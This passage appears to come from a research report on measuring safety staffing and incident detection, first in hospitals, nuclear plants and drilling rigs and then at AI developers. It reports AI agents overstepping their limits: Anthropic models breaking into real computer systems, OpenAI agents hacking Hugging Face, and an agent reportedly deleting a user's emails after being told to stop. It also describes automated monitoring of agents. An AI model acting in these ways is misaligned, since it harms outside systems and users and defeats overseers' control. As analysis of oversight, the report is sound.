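She had several reasons for this conclusion. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, but the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that chart review also found. Unpreventable drug reactions showed no link with the team measures she tested. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey answers, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the error rates for all but one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had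 hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

With only eight units, chance could account for the difference between correlations of 0.79 and 0.31. Differences in reporting probably do not explain the whole range of error rates. If all eight units had made errors equally often and investigators had detected 90% of them in the unit with the highest recorded rate, they would have detected only about 9% in the unit with the lowest. Edmondson acknowledged that her data could not separate errors made from errors detected. The study therefore shows that a low error rate can be a bad sign, because the teams that most need to improve may report the fewest errors, but it does not show that the open units were safer.

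### Looking harder finds more

Detection also depends on how hard an organisation looks for incidents. Elliott Haut and Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University discussed this problem, known as surveillance bias, in a 2011 commentary. Hospitals that look harder for complications find more of them and so may appear worse than their competitors, according to Pronovost (Clark, 2011).

*Evaluation of surveillance bias* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) found that hospitals with higher quality scores gave more of their patients treatment to prevent blood clots in the veins but had worse clot rates, even after risk adjustment. Recorded clot rates also rose with the use of scans that can detect clots. Surveillance bias, where hospitals that look harder find more clots, is the more likely explanation, because it is hard to see why better prevention would cause more clots. The link with scanning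 would prove little on its own, since doctors may order more scans where more patients have clots. Another possible explanation is that hospitals with high scores had sicker patients in ways the risk adjustment missed.

Hospitals' infection rates can be validly compared only if the hospitals all look for infections in the same way, as Lin, Hota and colleagues (2010) point out in *Quality of Traditional Surveillance for Public Reporting of Nosocomial Bloodstream Infection Rates*. Financial incentives can make this less likely, because a hospital that loses money for each infection it records has a reason not to look very hard. Talbot, Bratzler and colleagues list incentives for low rates among their concerns in *Public Reporting of Health Care–Associated Surveillance Data*.

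Even when everyone sees the same evidence, someone has to judge whether it shows an incident. In *The Dilemma of Assessment Bias in Infection Control Research*, Lin and Bonten warn that many definitions of infection require judgement, which can bias a study if the assessors know who received the treatment. A staffing study could reduce this bias by having assessors classify incidents from descriptions that leave out who was on duty.

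Regulators' records also depend on judgement. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes that NRC staff must decide whether a concern at a plant counts as a violation and how serious it is. Claims Journal's *Uneven Enforcement Suspected at Nuclear Plants* reports that the number of recorded violations varies widely between regions, which suggests that enforcement is inconsistent. This supports the suspicion that the regional differences in Olson and colleagues' 1981 data reflect differences between inspectors as well as between plants.

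*Evaluating the effect of local monitoring*, a study of French nuclear plants, warns that how closely inspectors monitor a plant may depend on how safe it seems. A plant with a poor reputation could then attract more scrutiny and have more problems recorded, which would seem to confirm the reputation whether or not it was deserved.

### Estimating what the record leaves out

The simplest remedy is to count only outcomes that are hard to miss, such as deaths or the loss of an aircraft. This works if every organisation records nearly all of them. But such outcomes are often too rare to compare, and may have different causes from the incidents staff deal with every week.

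Another remedy is to audit a random sample of the work. Suppose lab B's 20 incidents occurred in 1,000 test runs, and auditors re-examine 500 of those runs. On average they would find 10 incidents, 4 of them already on record, which gives the correct detection rate of 40%. But with so few incidents, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 12% to 74%. An audit of 100 runs would find only about two incidents, too few to estimate a rate. The method also assumes that the auditors miss nothing, so it fails if incidents left no trace.

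Researchers can avoid assuming that any source is complete if they have two independent ones. Suppose lab B's staff report 8 incidents, an automatic monitor flags 10, and 4 appear on both lists. Staff therefore reported 4 of the monitor's 10, or 40%. If they also reported 40% of all incidents, the total is

$$\frac{8 \times 10}{4} = 20$$

The two lists contain 14 different incidents between them, so both sources must have missed 6.

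The estimate depends on the sources being independent. If obvious incidents tend to appear on both lists and subtle ones on neither, the overlap will be too large. With 6 incidents on both lists, the estimated total would fall to about 13. If staff don't report what the monitor has already flagged, the overlap will be too small, and with 2 on both lists the estimate would double to 40. Researchers must also be able to tell when two entries describe the same incident, and both lists must be free of false alarms.

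### Separating violations from detection

Detection-controlled estimation uses a statistical model to separate how often something happens from how often people detect it. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) applied this method to more than 1,000 NRC inspections.

1. Assume that violations at plant $i$ follow a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda_i$, which depends on the plant's characteristics.
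2. Assume that inspector $j$ detects each violation with probability $p_j$, independently of the others.
3. Combine the two. The number of recorded violations then also follows a Poisson distribution, with mean $\lambda_i p_j$.
4. Find the values of $\lambda_i$ and $p_j$ that make the recorded numbers most probable.

The average number of recorded violations is the number that occur multiplied by the share detected, and the records alone don't show either figure. An average of 8 recorded violations could mean 10 violations and an 80% detection rate, or 20 violations and a 40% rate. To tell these apart, researchers need something that changes the detection rate without changing the number of violations.

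Comparing inspectors can help separate how often a plant breaks the rules from how often violations are detected. Suppose one inspector records an average of 8 violations at plant X and 4 at plant Y, while a colleague records 4 at X and 2 at Y. Both record twice as many at X as at Y, so X probably breaks the rules twice as often. The first inspector also finds twice as many violations as the colleague at each plant. These figures do not show how many violations both inspectors missed. Estimating that number requires a further assumption, such as that the first inspector misses nothing or that detection follows a particular mathematical curve.

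Feinstein used models of this general kind to rank plants by their tendency to break the rules and to study how much inspectors' detection rates varied. He also examined whether undetected violations were related to abnormal occurrences, the NRC's term for certain serious events. His models allowed for violations that persist from one inspection to the next. Otherwise, a plant could appear to get worse when a more thorough inspector found old problems.

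Comparing inspectors would be misleading if the NRC sent its best ones to the worst plants. The method is even harder to apply to an organisation's own safety staff, because they may both prevent incidents and detect them. Researchers would need something else that affects only detection, such as a monitoring system that teams received on different dates for reasons unrelated to their safety.

Workplace injuries may also go unreported. Jablonowski and Tolle, in *The Impacts of Supervisor Attributes and Supervision-Related Policies on Safety*, cite evidence of under-reporting in many industries, some of it deliberate and some due to ignorance. They studied supervisors (foremen) on nine of Shell's onshore drilling rigs in the United States. For each well, they added up injuries, fires, leaks, near misses, property damage and unsafe acts, then used detection-controlled estimation to model how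 many incidents occurred and whether the crew reported them.

Wells on which more foremen had worked had fewer incidents and a higher probability of reporting them. A simple count of recorded incidents would mix these two effects and understate the benefit. In one version of the model, each additional foreman was associated with about 37% fewer incidents. Jablonowski and Tolle estimated that a well with no recorded incidents had, on average, a 7% probability of having had one, and concluded that under-reporting was not a serious problem on these rigs.

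That conclusion deserves caution. The same version of the model implies that, for the fifth well a rig drilled, the probability of reporting was about 16% with three foremen and 98% with four, which is hard to believe. One foreman also appeared less likely than others to report incidents in one version of the model and more likely in another, although the second result was not statistically significant. To keep the calculations manageable, the researchers assumed that each crew reported either all of a well's incidents or none, so the model does not allow for a crew that reported an injury but left out two near misses.

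### Can near misses stand in for accidents?

Nuclear accidents are so rare that researchers use less serious events as signs of worsening safety, as Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) explain in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. Counts of these more frequent events also vary more between plants, which makes them easier to analyse. But near misses are easier to overlook than accidents, so differences in detection may distort their counts even more.

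The idea of a fixed ratio between near misses and accidents goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official. In 1931 he proposed that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt no one. The argument is that luck often decides the outcome. The same fault may make a crane drop a load beside a worker one day and on top of a worker the next. If one near miss in 300 becomes an accident, halving the near misses should halve the accidents.

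A fixed ratio would also make comparisons much faster. An organisation with 2 accidents a year would take 87 years to record the 174 incidents needed in the earlier training example. If it counted its 600 near misses a year instead, it would take less than four months.

However, the ratio differs between hazards. A factory might have 290 trips a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being fatal, and 10 gas leaks, each with a 1 in 10 chance. It could then expect 0.29 deaths a year from trips and 1 from leaks. Halving the trips would reduce near misses by 48% but expected deaths by only 11%. Jablonowski and Tolle's total has this weakness, because an unsafe act counts as much as a fire.

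Staffing can change the ratio of near misses to accidents too, because extra checkers turn some accidents into near misses. A fixed ratio is more plausible for a single type of hazard with the same safeguards, but studies of staffing often compare teams because their safeguards differ.

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor programme accounts for differences in severity by estimating how close each event came to damaging the reactor core. Analysts enter the failures that occurred into a computer model of the plant, then calculate the probability that further failures would have led to core damage. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and will suffer core damage if both backup generators fail. If each generator independently fails 1 time in 100, the probability of core damage is 1 in 10,000. If one generator was already out of service, the probability is 1 in 100, so that event should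 count 100 times as much, even though both are losses of power.

This weighting matters because events can differ widely in risk. In the NRC's *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (2002), the increase in the probability of core damage ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. The researchers reviewed 48 events, set aside 11 in which people's actions played no part, and analysed the other 37. They calculated the risk for 23 of these because the computer models did not cover the rest. On average, human error accounted for 62% of the added risk.

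That figure would probably be lower for nuclear events in general, because the researchers looked for events in which human performance was a major contributor. They found several human errors in every event they analysed, but did not examine comparable periods in which nothing went wrong. The study also does not show whether better-staffed plants had fewer or milder precursors.

Its most useful finding for research on staffing is that latent errors, whose effects stayed hidden until the event, were four times as common as errors made while responding to it. The latent errors included design and maintenance mistakes and failures to correct known problems, and 81% of the events involved errors in design or design changes. A researcher who linked each event only to the operators on duty would therefore miss many of the people whose work contributed to it.

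A precursor score also depends on the plant model. If the model omits a way for the core to overheat, or treats two failures as independent when a single maintenance mistake could cause both, some dangerous events will score too low. The NRC's researchers warned that models might need to represent such dependence better.

Incident records include only the problems that someone has found. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2013), a US advocacy group, reports that many of the near misses at US nuclear plants in 2012 involved faults that tests and inspections had missed for years, sometimes decades. If a plant hires better engineers who uncover such faults, it may record more near misses even as it becomes safer. Recording when each fault began, as well as when someone found it, would help researchers tell new dangers from old ones.

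## What is known about who works at AI developers?

AI developers publish very little about their staff, and most of what outsiders know comes from estimates, company announcements and accounts from former employees. By comparison, researchers can count hospital staff from rosters and nuclear reactor operators from the licences regulators issue.

### The Glass.ai count

Glass.ai searched online for safety staff in March 2026, after the developers had declined to give staff figures. It found 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including 119 at Anthropic. They were about 3.4% of the four companies' estimated 11,000 employees.

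These people deal with very different hazards. According to Mint, the search covered work on aligning models with human values, keeping them secure and preventing them from sending users into psychosis. Someone who protects a company's servers may do nothing to prevent psychosis in users. The count also includes bug-bounty participants, who are usually outsiders, so some of the 373 may not be among the 11,000 employees.

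A search like this misses people with no online profile and those whose job title is only "member of technical staff", unless something else reveals what they do. It can also include people who mention safety but mainly do other work. If the four companies had 500 safety staff, and the search found 60% of them and wrongly included 0.7% of the other 10,500 employees, it would count about 373 people. It would count almost the same number if there were 1,000 safety staff and it found 37% of them with no false inclusions.

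OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, but none gave its own figure. xAI did not reply. The three companies may well be right, because people without public profiles are easy to miss. But the companies also benefit from a higher number, and nobody can check their claim without knowing whom they would count. Even the ranking of the companies is uncertain, because safety staff are easier to find at companies that write more about them online.

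### Engineers who moved to safety work

Anthropic has since described two large staff moves, although it did not give a new total. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the first. In a campaign that began in early April, the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers from model training to safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

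The 150 engineers outnumber all the safety staff Glass.ai had found at Anthropic a few weeks earlier. A researcher who counted them as safety staff would have seen the total more than double from March to May, and perhaps fall sharply by July. It is also unclear whether all of them should count, because reliability work can mean keeping a service running rather than preventing harm.

Anthropic began the move months before it disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems, and not in response to those incidents, although it published this account a month after the disclosure. Its stated reason was that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, because its newest model was a likely target for well-resourced attackers and its staff were using many more autonomous agents.

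The growing danger of the work explains the move better than reverse causation does. That danger is a confounder, because more capable models can also cause more incidents.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. The company also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The summer's incidents probably still had some influence, since Anthropic had written in August that they made better security more urgent.

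### Separate safety teams or everyone's job

Anthropic objected to the Glass.ai count partly because of how the company organises safety work. It said that safety was "not siloed into one function", and in its Frontier Safety Roadmap it expects many of its safety goals to need people from many departments. But it also has dedicated safety teams. One team, described on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, looks for early signs of misalignment and works with a separate Safeguards organisation that builds protections into released products.

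xAI seems to rely much more on spreading the work. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led its research and safety efforts, left in February 2026, as Nolan (2026), in *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company*, reported. The next day Elon Musk told staff that the company would have four core areas. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) lists them as the Grok chatbot and voice product, coding, video, and an AI-run software business called Macrohard. Musk said some of the departures were part of a reorganisation to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*.

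Two former xAI employees spoke anonymously to The Verge for *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026). One said the company had let its safety team go, leaving little review of its models beyond basic filters. The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever" at the company. They may have had grievances, and a safety group could still exist inside one of the company's four areas. But their accounts agree, and the organisation chart that Musk published does not mention a safety team.

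Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety" and said that Tesla and SpaceX have no large, separate safety department, according to a news item republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The comparison is weak because he chose two of his own companies and both answer to outside regulators. US authorities license SpaceX's launches and can order Tesla to recall cars.

There is a good argument for spreading safety work across a company, because the people who build a model know things about it that a separate team may learn too late, and a small team cannot read every change. But an engineer responsible for a launch date has a reason not to find problems that would delay it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority at NASA to remove this conflict. A company can spread the work and still avoid the conflict if someone who does not depend on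 the launch can stop the launch. A headcount or an organisation chart would not necessarily show whether such a person exists.

### OpenAI's changes in 2026

In late 2023, OpenAI had a Safety Systems team working on preventing misuse of existing products and a Superalignment team working on the safety of much more capable future models, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*. When it announced Superalignment, the company promised to use 20% of its computing power for safety research, but it dissolved the team within a year.

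Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left in July 2026 as the company merged its safety and research work. One executive would be in charge of both, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. This could bring safety staff closer to decisions about how to train models, but it could also leave them reporting to someone whose success depends on finishing those models quickly.

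In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), neither side disputes that senior staff within existing teams had taken responsibility for separate subjects such as cyber and biological risk.

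Nobody appears to have lost a job in that change, so it would not show up in a headcount. It could still matter for safety if nobody now considers the risks together, because a model's biological knowledge and its hacking ability might each look acceptable to a specialist but be dangerous in combination. Jain's role could include that overview, but her title alone is not enough to tell whether it does. The reported break-up came soon after the Hugging Face hack, but the hack did not necessarily cause it. The Financial Times linked the break-up to a wider streamlining of the company.

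In October OpenAI defended dismissing three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR, an outside organisation that investigated the Hugging Face hack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR. He believed the company had really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

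OpenAI alleged a more serious breach than the researchers had described but gave no details, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Losing three people barely changes OpenAI's headcount, but the researchers warned that colleagues might now be afraid to raise concerns or work with outside groups. If they are right, OpenAI could detect a smaller share of its safety problems, which could make its safety record look better even if safety had worsened.

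David Robinson, who compared AI developers unfavourably with aviation, resigned after the dismissals. Kommersant calls him the head of OpenAI's safety department, although in August the company had called Jain its head of safety. Researchers who classify staff by published job titles will often encounter this kind of ambiguity.

### What each source of workforce data captures

Researchers who want better figures than the Glass.ai count could draw on several kinds of records.

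| Source | What it can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Professional profiles | Job titles, earlier employers, degrees | People without a profile, recent moves, how people divide their time |
| Job postings | Roles and skills a company wants | Whether anyone took the job, moves within the company |
| Author lists | Who contributed to published research | Unpublished work, hours spent, authority over releases |
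| Visa filings | Job title, pay and location of foreign staff the company sponsors | Everyone who needs no sponsorship |
| Company reports | Internal moves, and totals if the company gives them | Whatever the company leaves out |

Job postings are easy to misread. OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, says that Anthropic was hiring 32 safety and security specialists. Adding these to the 119 could overstate the total, because some may replace people who have left and some posts may stay empty. The title of xAI's *Manager, Safety Operations*, a vacancy in Bastrop, Texas, is also ambiguous, since it could refer to the safety of AI models, users or a workplace.

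Unlike a headcount, an author list can show when work depends heavily on one person. According to the Bloomberg column, one person was the main author of the 84-page constitution that sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave. If so, that person's departure could matter more than the loss of several others. But an author list does not show who reviewed the document or who could have rejected it.

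The overlap method described earlier for incidents can also help estimate the total from two incomplete lists. An estimate from profiles and author lists would probably be too low, because people who publish research are also likely to keep a public profile.

None of the outside sources would reliably have revealed Anthropic's reassignment of 150 engineers, because few people update a profile for a job that lasts a few months. Only the company could report it, and it did so almost five months after the campaign began. Unless companies are required to report on their staffing, researchers have to rely on them to disclose such changes and define them consistently.

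### What would count as a credential?

AI safety work does not require a licence, unlike nursing or operating a reactor. The recruitment post *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* is aimed at people with a strong background in machine learning and includes the line "No specific safety experience needed". Anthropic's Alignment Science team looks for research scientists and engineers with strong experimental skills, and works closely with a fellowship programme. In both cases, Anthropic is hiring for general technical ability and expects people to learn about safety on the job.

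That may be reasonable in such a new field, but it leaves researchers without an obvious credential to count. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone can do research, but not that they can detect concealed behaviour in a model. A fellowship is more specific, but competitive programmes select able people, so their graduates might do well even if they learned nothing from the training.

Evidence from other industries favours testing candidates on a narrow, practical task. Chromium reviewers who had taken part in security fixes were less likely to miss vulnerabilities, whereas total reviewing experience did not help. An equivalent test for AI might give candidates a model with a planted flaw and record whether they find it. The test would need frequent updates, because experience with one generation of models may not prepare people for the failures of the next. It would be a useful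 predictor only if people who passed later prevented or caught more problems than similar people who failed.

A 2020 experiment tested whether AI engineers' characteristics affect what they build. In *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues had about 400 engineers write algorithms to predict people's mathematical ability. They randomly varied the training data, incentives, reminders about bias and technical advice that the engineers received. Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. The researchers found no evidence that female engineers, engineers from minorities or those who scored low on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased algorithms.

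However, engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups improved them. The arithmetic is simple. If two predictions have equally variable errors with a correlation of $\rho$, averaging them multiplies the variance of the error by

$$\frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

Averaging two equally accurate estimates removes 10% of the variance if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and 40% if the correlation is 0.2. A mixed team can therefore do better than a uniform one even if its members are no better individually.

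Random assignment makes this stronger evidence about the effects of data and incentives than a comparison between companies would be. However, the experiment did not randomise the engineers' characteristics, and biased predictions of test scores are very different from a model escaping its testing environment. The work has also changed since 2020. The engineers in the experiment wrote their own algorithms, whereas Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

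### When models do much of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its research and development is done by AI, using a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at that level in 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic based the estimate on internal records such as Slack messages, and reported no work at AL5.

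About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, or roughly 250 for each of the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found in March. This ratio is crude, because the figures come from different months and most safety staff do not supervise agents. Still, it is closer to the number of patients per nurse than a headcount is, because it relates staff to the work they may have to check.

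Staffing can fall sharply relative to workload even when headcount stays constant. Suppose 100 reviewers each work 40 hours a week and together check 1,000 changes in that time, so each change gets four hours of review. If AI agents raise the number of changes to 4,000 a week, the same reviewers can give each one only an hour. According to The Next Web, Anthropic has already found that human code review limits how fast it can work.

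Anthropic had a similar problem with the environments in which its models practise tasks during training. By spring 2026 it was producing these environments faster than it could check them, and a person had to judge each one that the automated checks flagged. The company froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings. Anthropic suspects, but has not established, that the remaining flaws contributed to its incidents. If they did, this would be a case where too little checking did harm.

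Automated monitors now do most of the checking of agents. They screen every action before an agent carries it out, and in August they blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. Counting only human safety staff would miss nearly all of this checking. But counting each monitor as another reviewer would overstate the protection if monitors and agents made similar errors, as engineers from the same group did in the 2020 experiment.

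Computing power is another measure of the effort that goes into safety. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. Of the portion used for research by AI itself, about 12% went to safety. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that these figures are conservative, because the company counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. The figures also cover only that week, which came before Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

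Neither percentage can replace a staffing figure, because a few expert hours may prevent more harm than a large amount of computing. Researchers describing an AI developer's workforce would need to record the people, the models they use, how much work those models produce and how much of it a qualified person examines. They would also need to record the date of each new model, since replacing one model can change the abilities of thousands of agents at once without anyone joining or leaving.

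## What records exist of AI developers' safety incidents?

Most public records of AI incidents come from news reports, because developers seldom report their own. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three public databases into 9,001 incidents since 2016 and found that the companies that provide or use AI systems reported fewer than 2% of them.

### The main public collections

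Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. The harm need not be severe, but it should be one that probably would not have happened in the same way without AI. The database held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). 123 named contributors had made 84% of its 5,866 submissions, so the collection depends heavily on what a small group of people read.

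The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs the largely automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Software groups news articles about the same event, and language models label the event an incident if AI led to harm, or a hazard if it plausibly could. Each event takes the label that fits most of its articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an event first labelled an incident is relabelled a hazard if two of its three articles are about a hazard. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By mid-September 2026, the OECD listed about 17,048 in total.

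The monitor had about six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, although both rely mainly on the news. Some of the difference is double counting. The software groups articles within a four-day window, so it can count a story twice if the story returns to the news a month later. It also sometimes counts general articles about a type of harm as incidents.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a tracker that uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's reports by risk, cause and severity, but adds no incidents of its own. The Agent Incident Registry, a newer collection, requires details of how an AI agent was involved. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) reports that these details are optional in the AI Incident Database and not explicit in the OECD and MIT collections.

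The AI Incident Database leaves out many near misses that safety staff would catch. Its editors count a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects the fault and shuts itself down usually does not. The editors also normally exclude errors confined to testing. An older version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* classed only 2% of incidents as occurring before a system's release. The database's rules suit an archive of public harm, but a developer whose staff caught twice as many dangerous faults before release might see no change in its record.

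### How far coders agree

Researchers often measure agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For de Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, two researchers judged whether 100 incidents had happened at work and reached a kappa of 0.79. If each put 23 of the 100 in that category, they would have agreed on about 65 by chance, and a kappa of 0.79 would mean that they agreed on about 93.

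Coders find it harder to agree on what caused an incident than on what harm it did. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, agreement was acceptable on the type of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. Researchers studying staffing need to know how a system failed before they can ask whether better-qualified staff would have prevented the failure.

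Language models now do much of this coding. Allmendinger and colleagues used two, which agreed with each other on who had provided the AI system (kappa 0.86 to 0.92) and, less closely, on who had deployed it (0.66 to 0.84). Both models came from Anthropic, so they might make the same mistakes, although the main one also agreed closely with a human coder on 100 incidents (0.92). MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared its model's ratings with experts' on only ten incidents. Labels can be wrong even when coders agree perfectly, because coders usually read the same news articles and repeat the same errors.

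### Famous companies and other people's mistakes

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that large technology companies had developed or deployed the system in 35% of 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The paper warns that this sample does not represent AI harms in general, because journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories and few of those stories reach the database. Many of the incidents also have little to do with general-purpose models. At least 41 were car crashes involving Tesla, which the paper counts as a large technology company.

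Suppose two developers' models cause harm equally often per conversation. If one developer has ten times as many conversations, and journalists are twice as likely to report its failures, that developer will have 20 times as many recorded incidents. Atherton and McGregor warn against using incident counts to compare safety without measuring exposure and accounting for these biases.

Many records concern people who used a model rather than the company that trained it. Richards and colleagues found that the developer and the deployer were the same in only about 45% of incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) classed 27 of the 148 records added from May to July as scams and impersonation, 25 as political influence campaigns, and 19 as errors in court filings, journalism and other formal documents. Only 11 were about AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and several of those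 involved outside attackers.

Some incidents are hard to attribute to the developer alone, such as a law firm's court filing with citations invented by an AI model. The developer's staff might have made such errors rarer, but someone at the firm could also have checked the citations. A researcher who counts the incident against the developer is partly measuring the law firm's staffing.

Searching by company name can also return incidents that provide little evidence of how safely the company builds AI. In one record, an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Meta's AI alignment director after she told it to stop. This incident is connected to Meta because the person affected worked there.

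The database's growth is also a poor guide to how often harm occurs. Its editors added 109 records from February to April, according to Atherton's earlier roundup, and 148 in the next three months, 36% more. But Atherton had searched for older cases from Kosovo, and says such clusters partly reflect what editors chose to research.

### A staffing change recorded as a hazard

The OECD monitor's entry *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* labels the reported closure of OpenAI's Preparedness team an "AI Hazard". OpenAI denies closing the team. The entry's AI-generated explanation is that removing dedicated oversight plausibly makes future incidents more likely, although no harm has been reported.

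Using this record to test whether safety staff prevent hazards would be circular, because the monitor's classification of a safety team's closure as a hazard already assumes that they do. Suppose a developer has two hazards in the year before it closes a safety team and two in the year after, not counting the closure. Counting it raises the second year's total to three, so hazards appear to rise by 50% although nothing else has changed.

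The same monitor also has an entry on Anthropic's recruitment of safety specialists. Another entry covers an experiment by a startup called Emergence, in which agents powered by Claude, Gemini and Grok developed their own shorthand in a simulation. Because outside experiments can add entries, developers whose models outsiders study most may have more of them.

Using only events labelled as incidents would remove the Preparedness entry, but also genuine near misses. It is safer to read each entry and drop those about how a company is organised before matching the rest with staffing data.

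### Incidents at four developers in 2026

The table gives examples from 2026. The first five are allegations or reports listed in Atherton's roundup, with the dates the editors assigned to them.

| Date | Developer | What happened | Who was using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March | Meta | An internal agent gave advice that exposed sensitive data to unauthorised employees | Meta |
| 1 May | Google | Scammers used Gemini to create phishing websites | Outsiders |
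| 6 May | Anthropic | Claude produced false quotations for a court filing | A customer |
| 31 May | Meta | A support bot enabled takeovers of well-known Instagram accounts | Meta |
| 10 June | OpenAI | Accounts linked to China used ChatGPT in covert political campaigns | Outsiders |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI | AI agents hacked Hugging Face | OpenAI |

In three of the six cases, the developer was running its own system. These cases are the most useful for studying developers' staff, because the same company trained the model, decided what it could do and was responsible for monitoring it.

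The time a developer took to discover and disclose an incident is much harder to measure. The AI Incident Database's standard record gives the date of the event and the publication date of each report, but has no field for who found the problem or when the developer learned of it. Its editors added the March incident at Meta at least six weeks after it happened, but that delay includes their own backlog.

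The Hugging Face hack has a clearer timeline. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident, the attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. A database entry written on 17 July therefore could not have named OpenAI as the developer. A researcher who measured only the time to first disclosure would wrongly credit OpenAI with Hugging Face's quick announcement.

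News reports also rarely contain enough detail to show whether staffing contributed. Richards and colleagues cite the fatal Uber crash as an exception, because official investigators published their findings. Another researcher used those findings to identify 24 sources of risk, some organisational. Anthropic's account of its problems checking training environments is more useful than a typical news report, although nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

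### What the law requires developers to report

Laws in California, New York and the European Union require some developers to report incidents to the authorities, but the laws will add little to the public record.

| Law | Which incidents | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, some security breaches and loss of control | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
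| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly similar | State authorities | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice, depending on severity |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | Up to 15 days, less for the gravest |

California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The EU's duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

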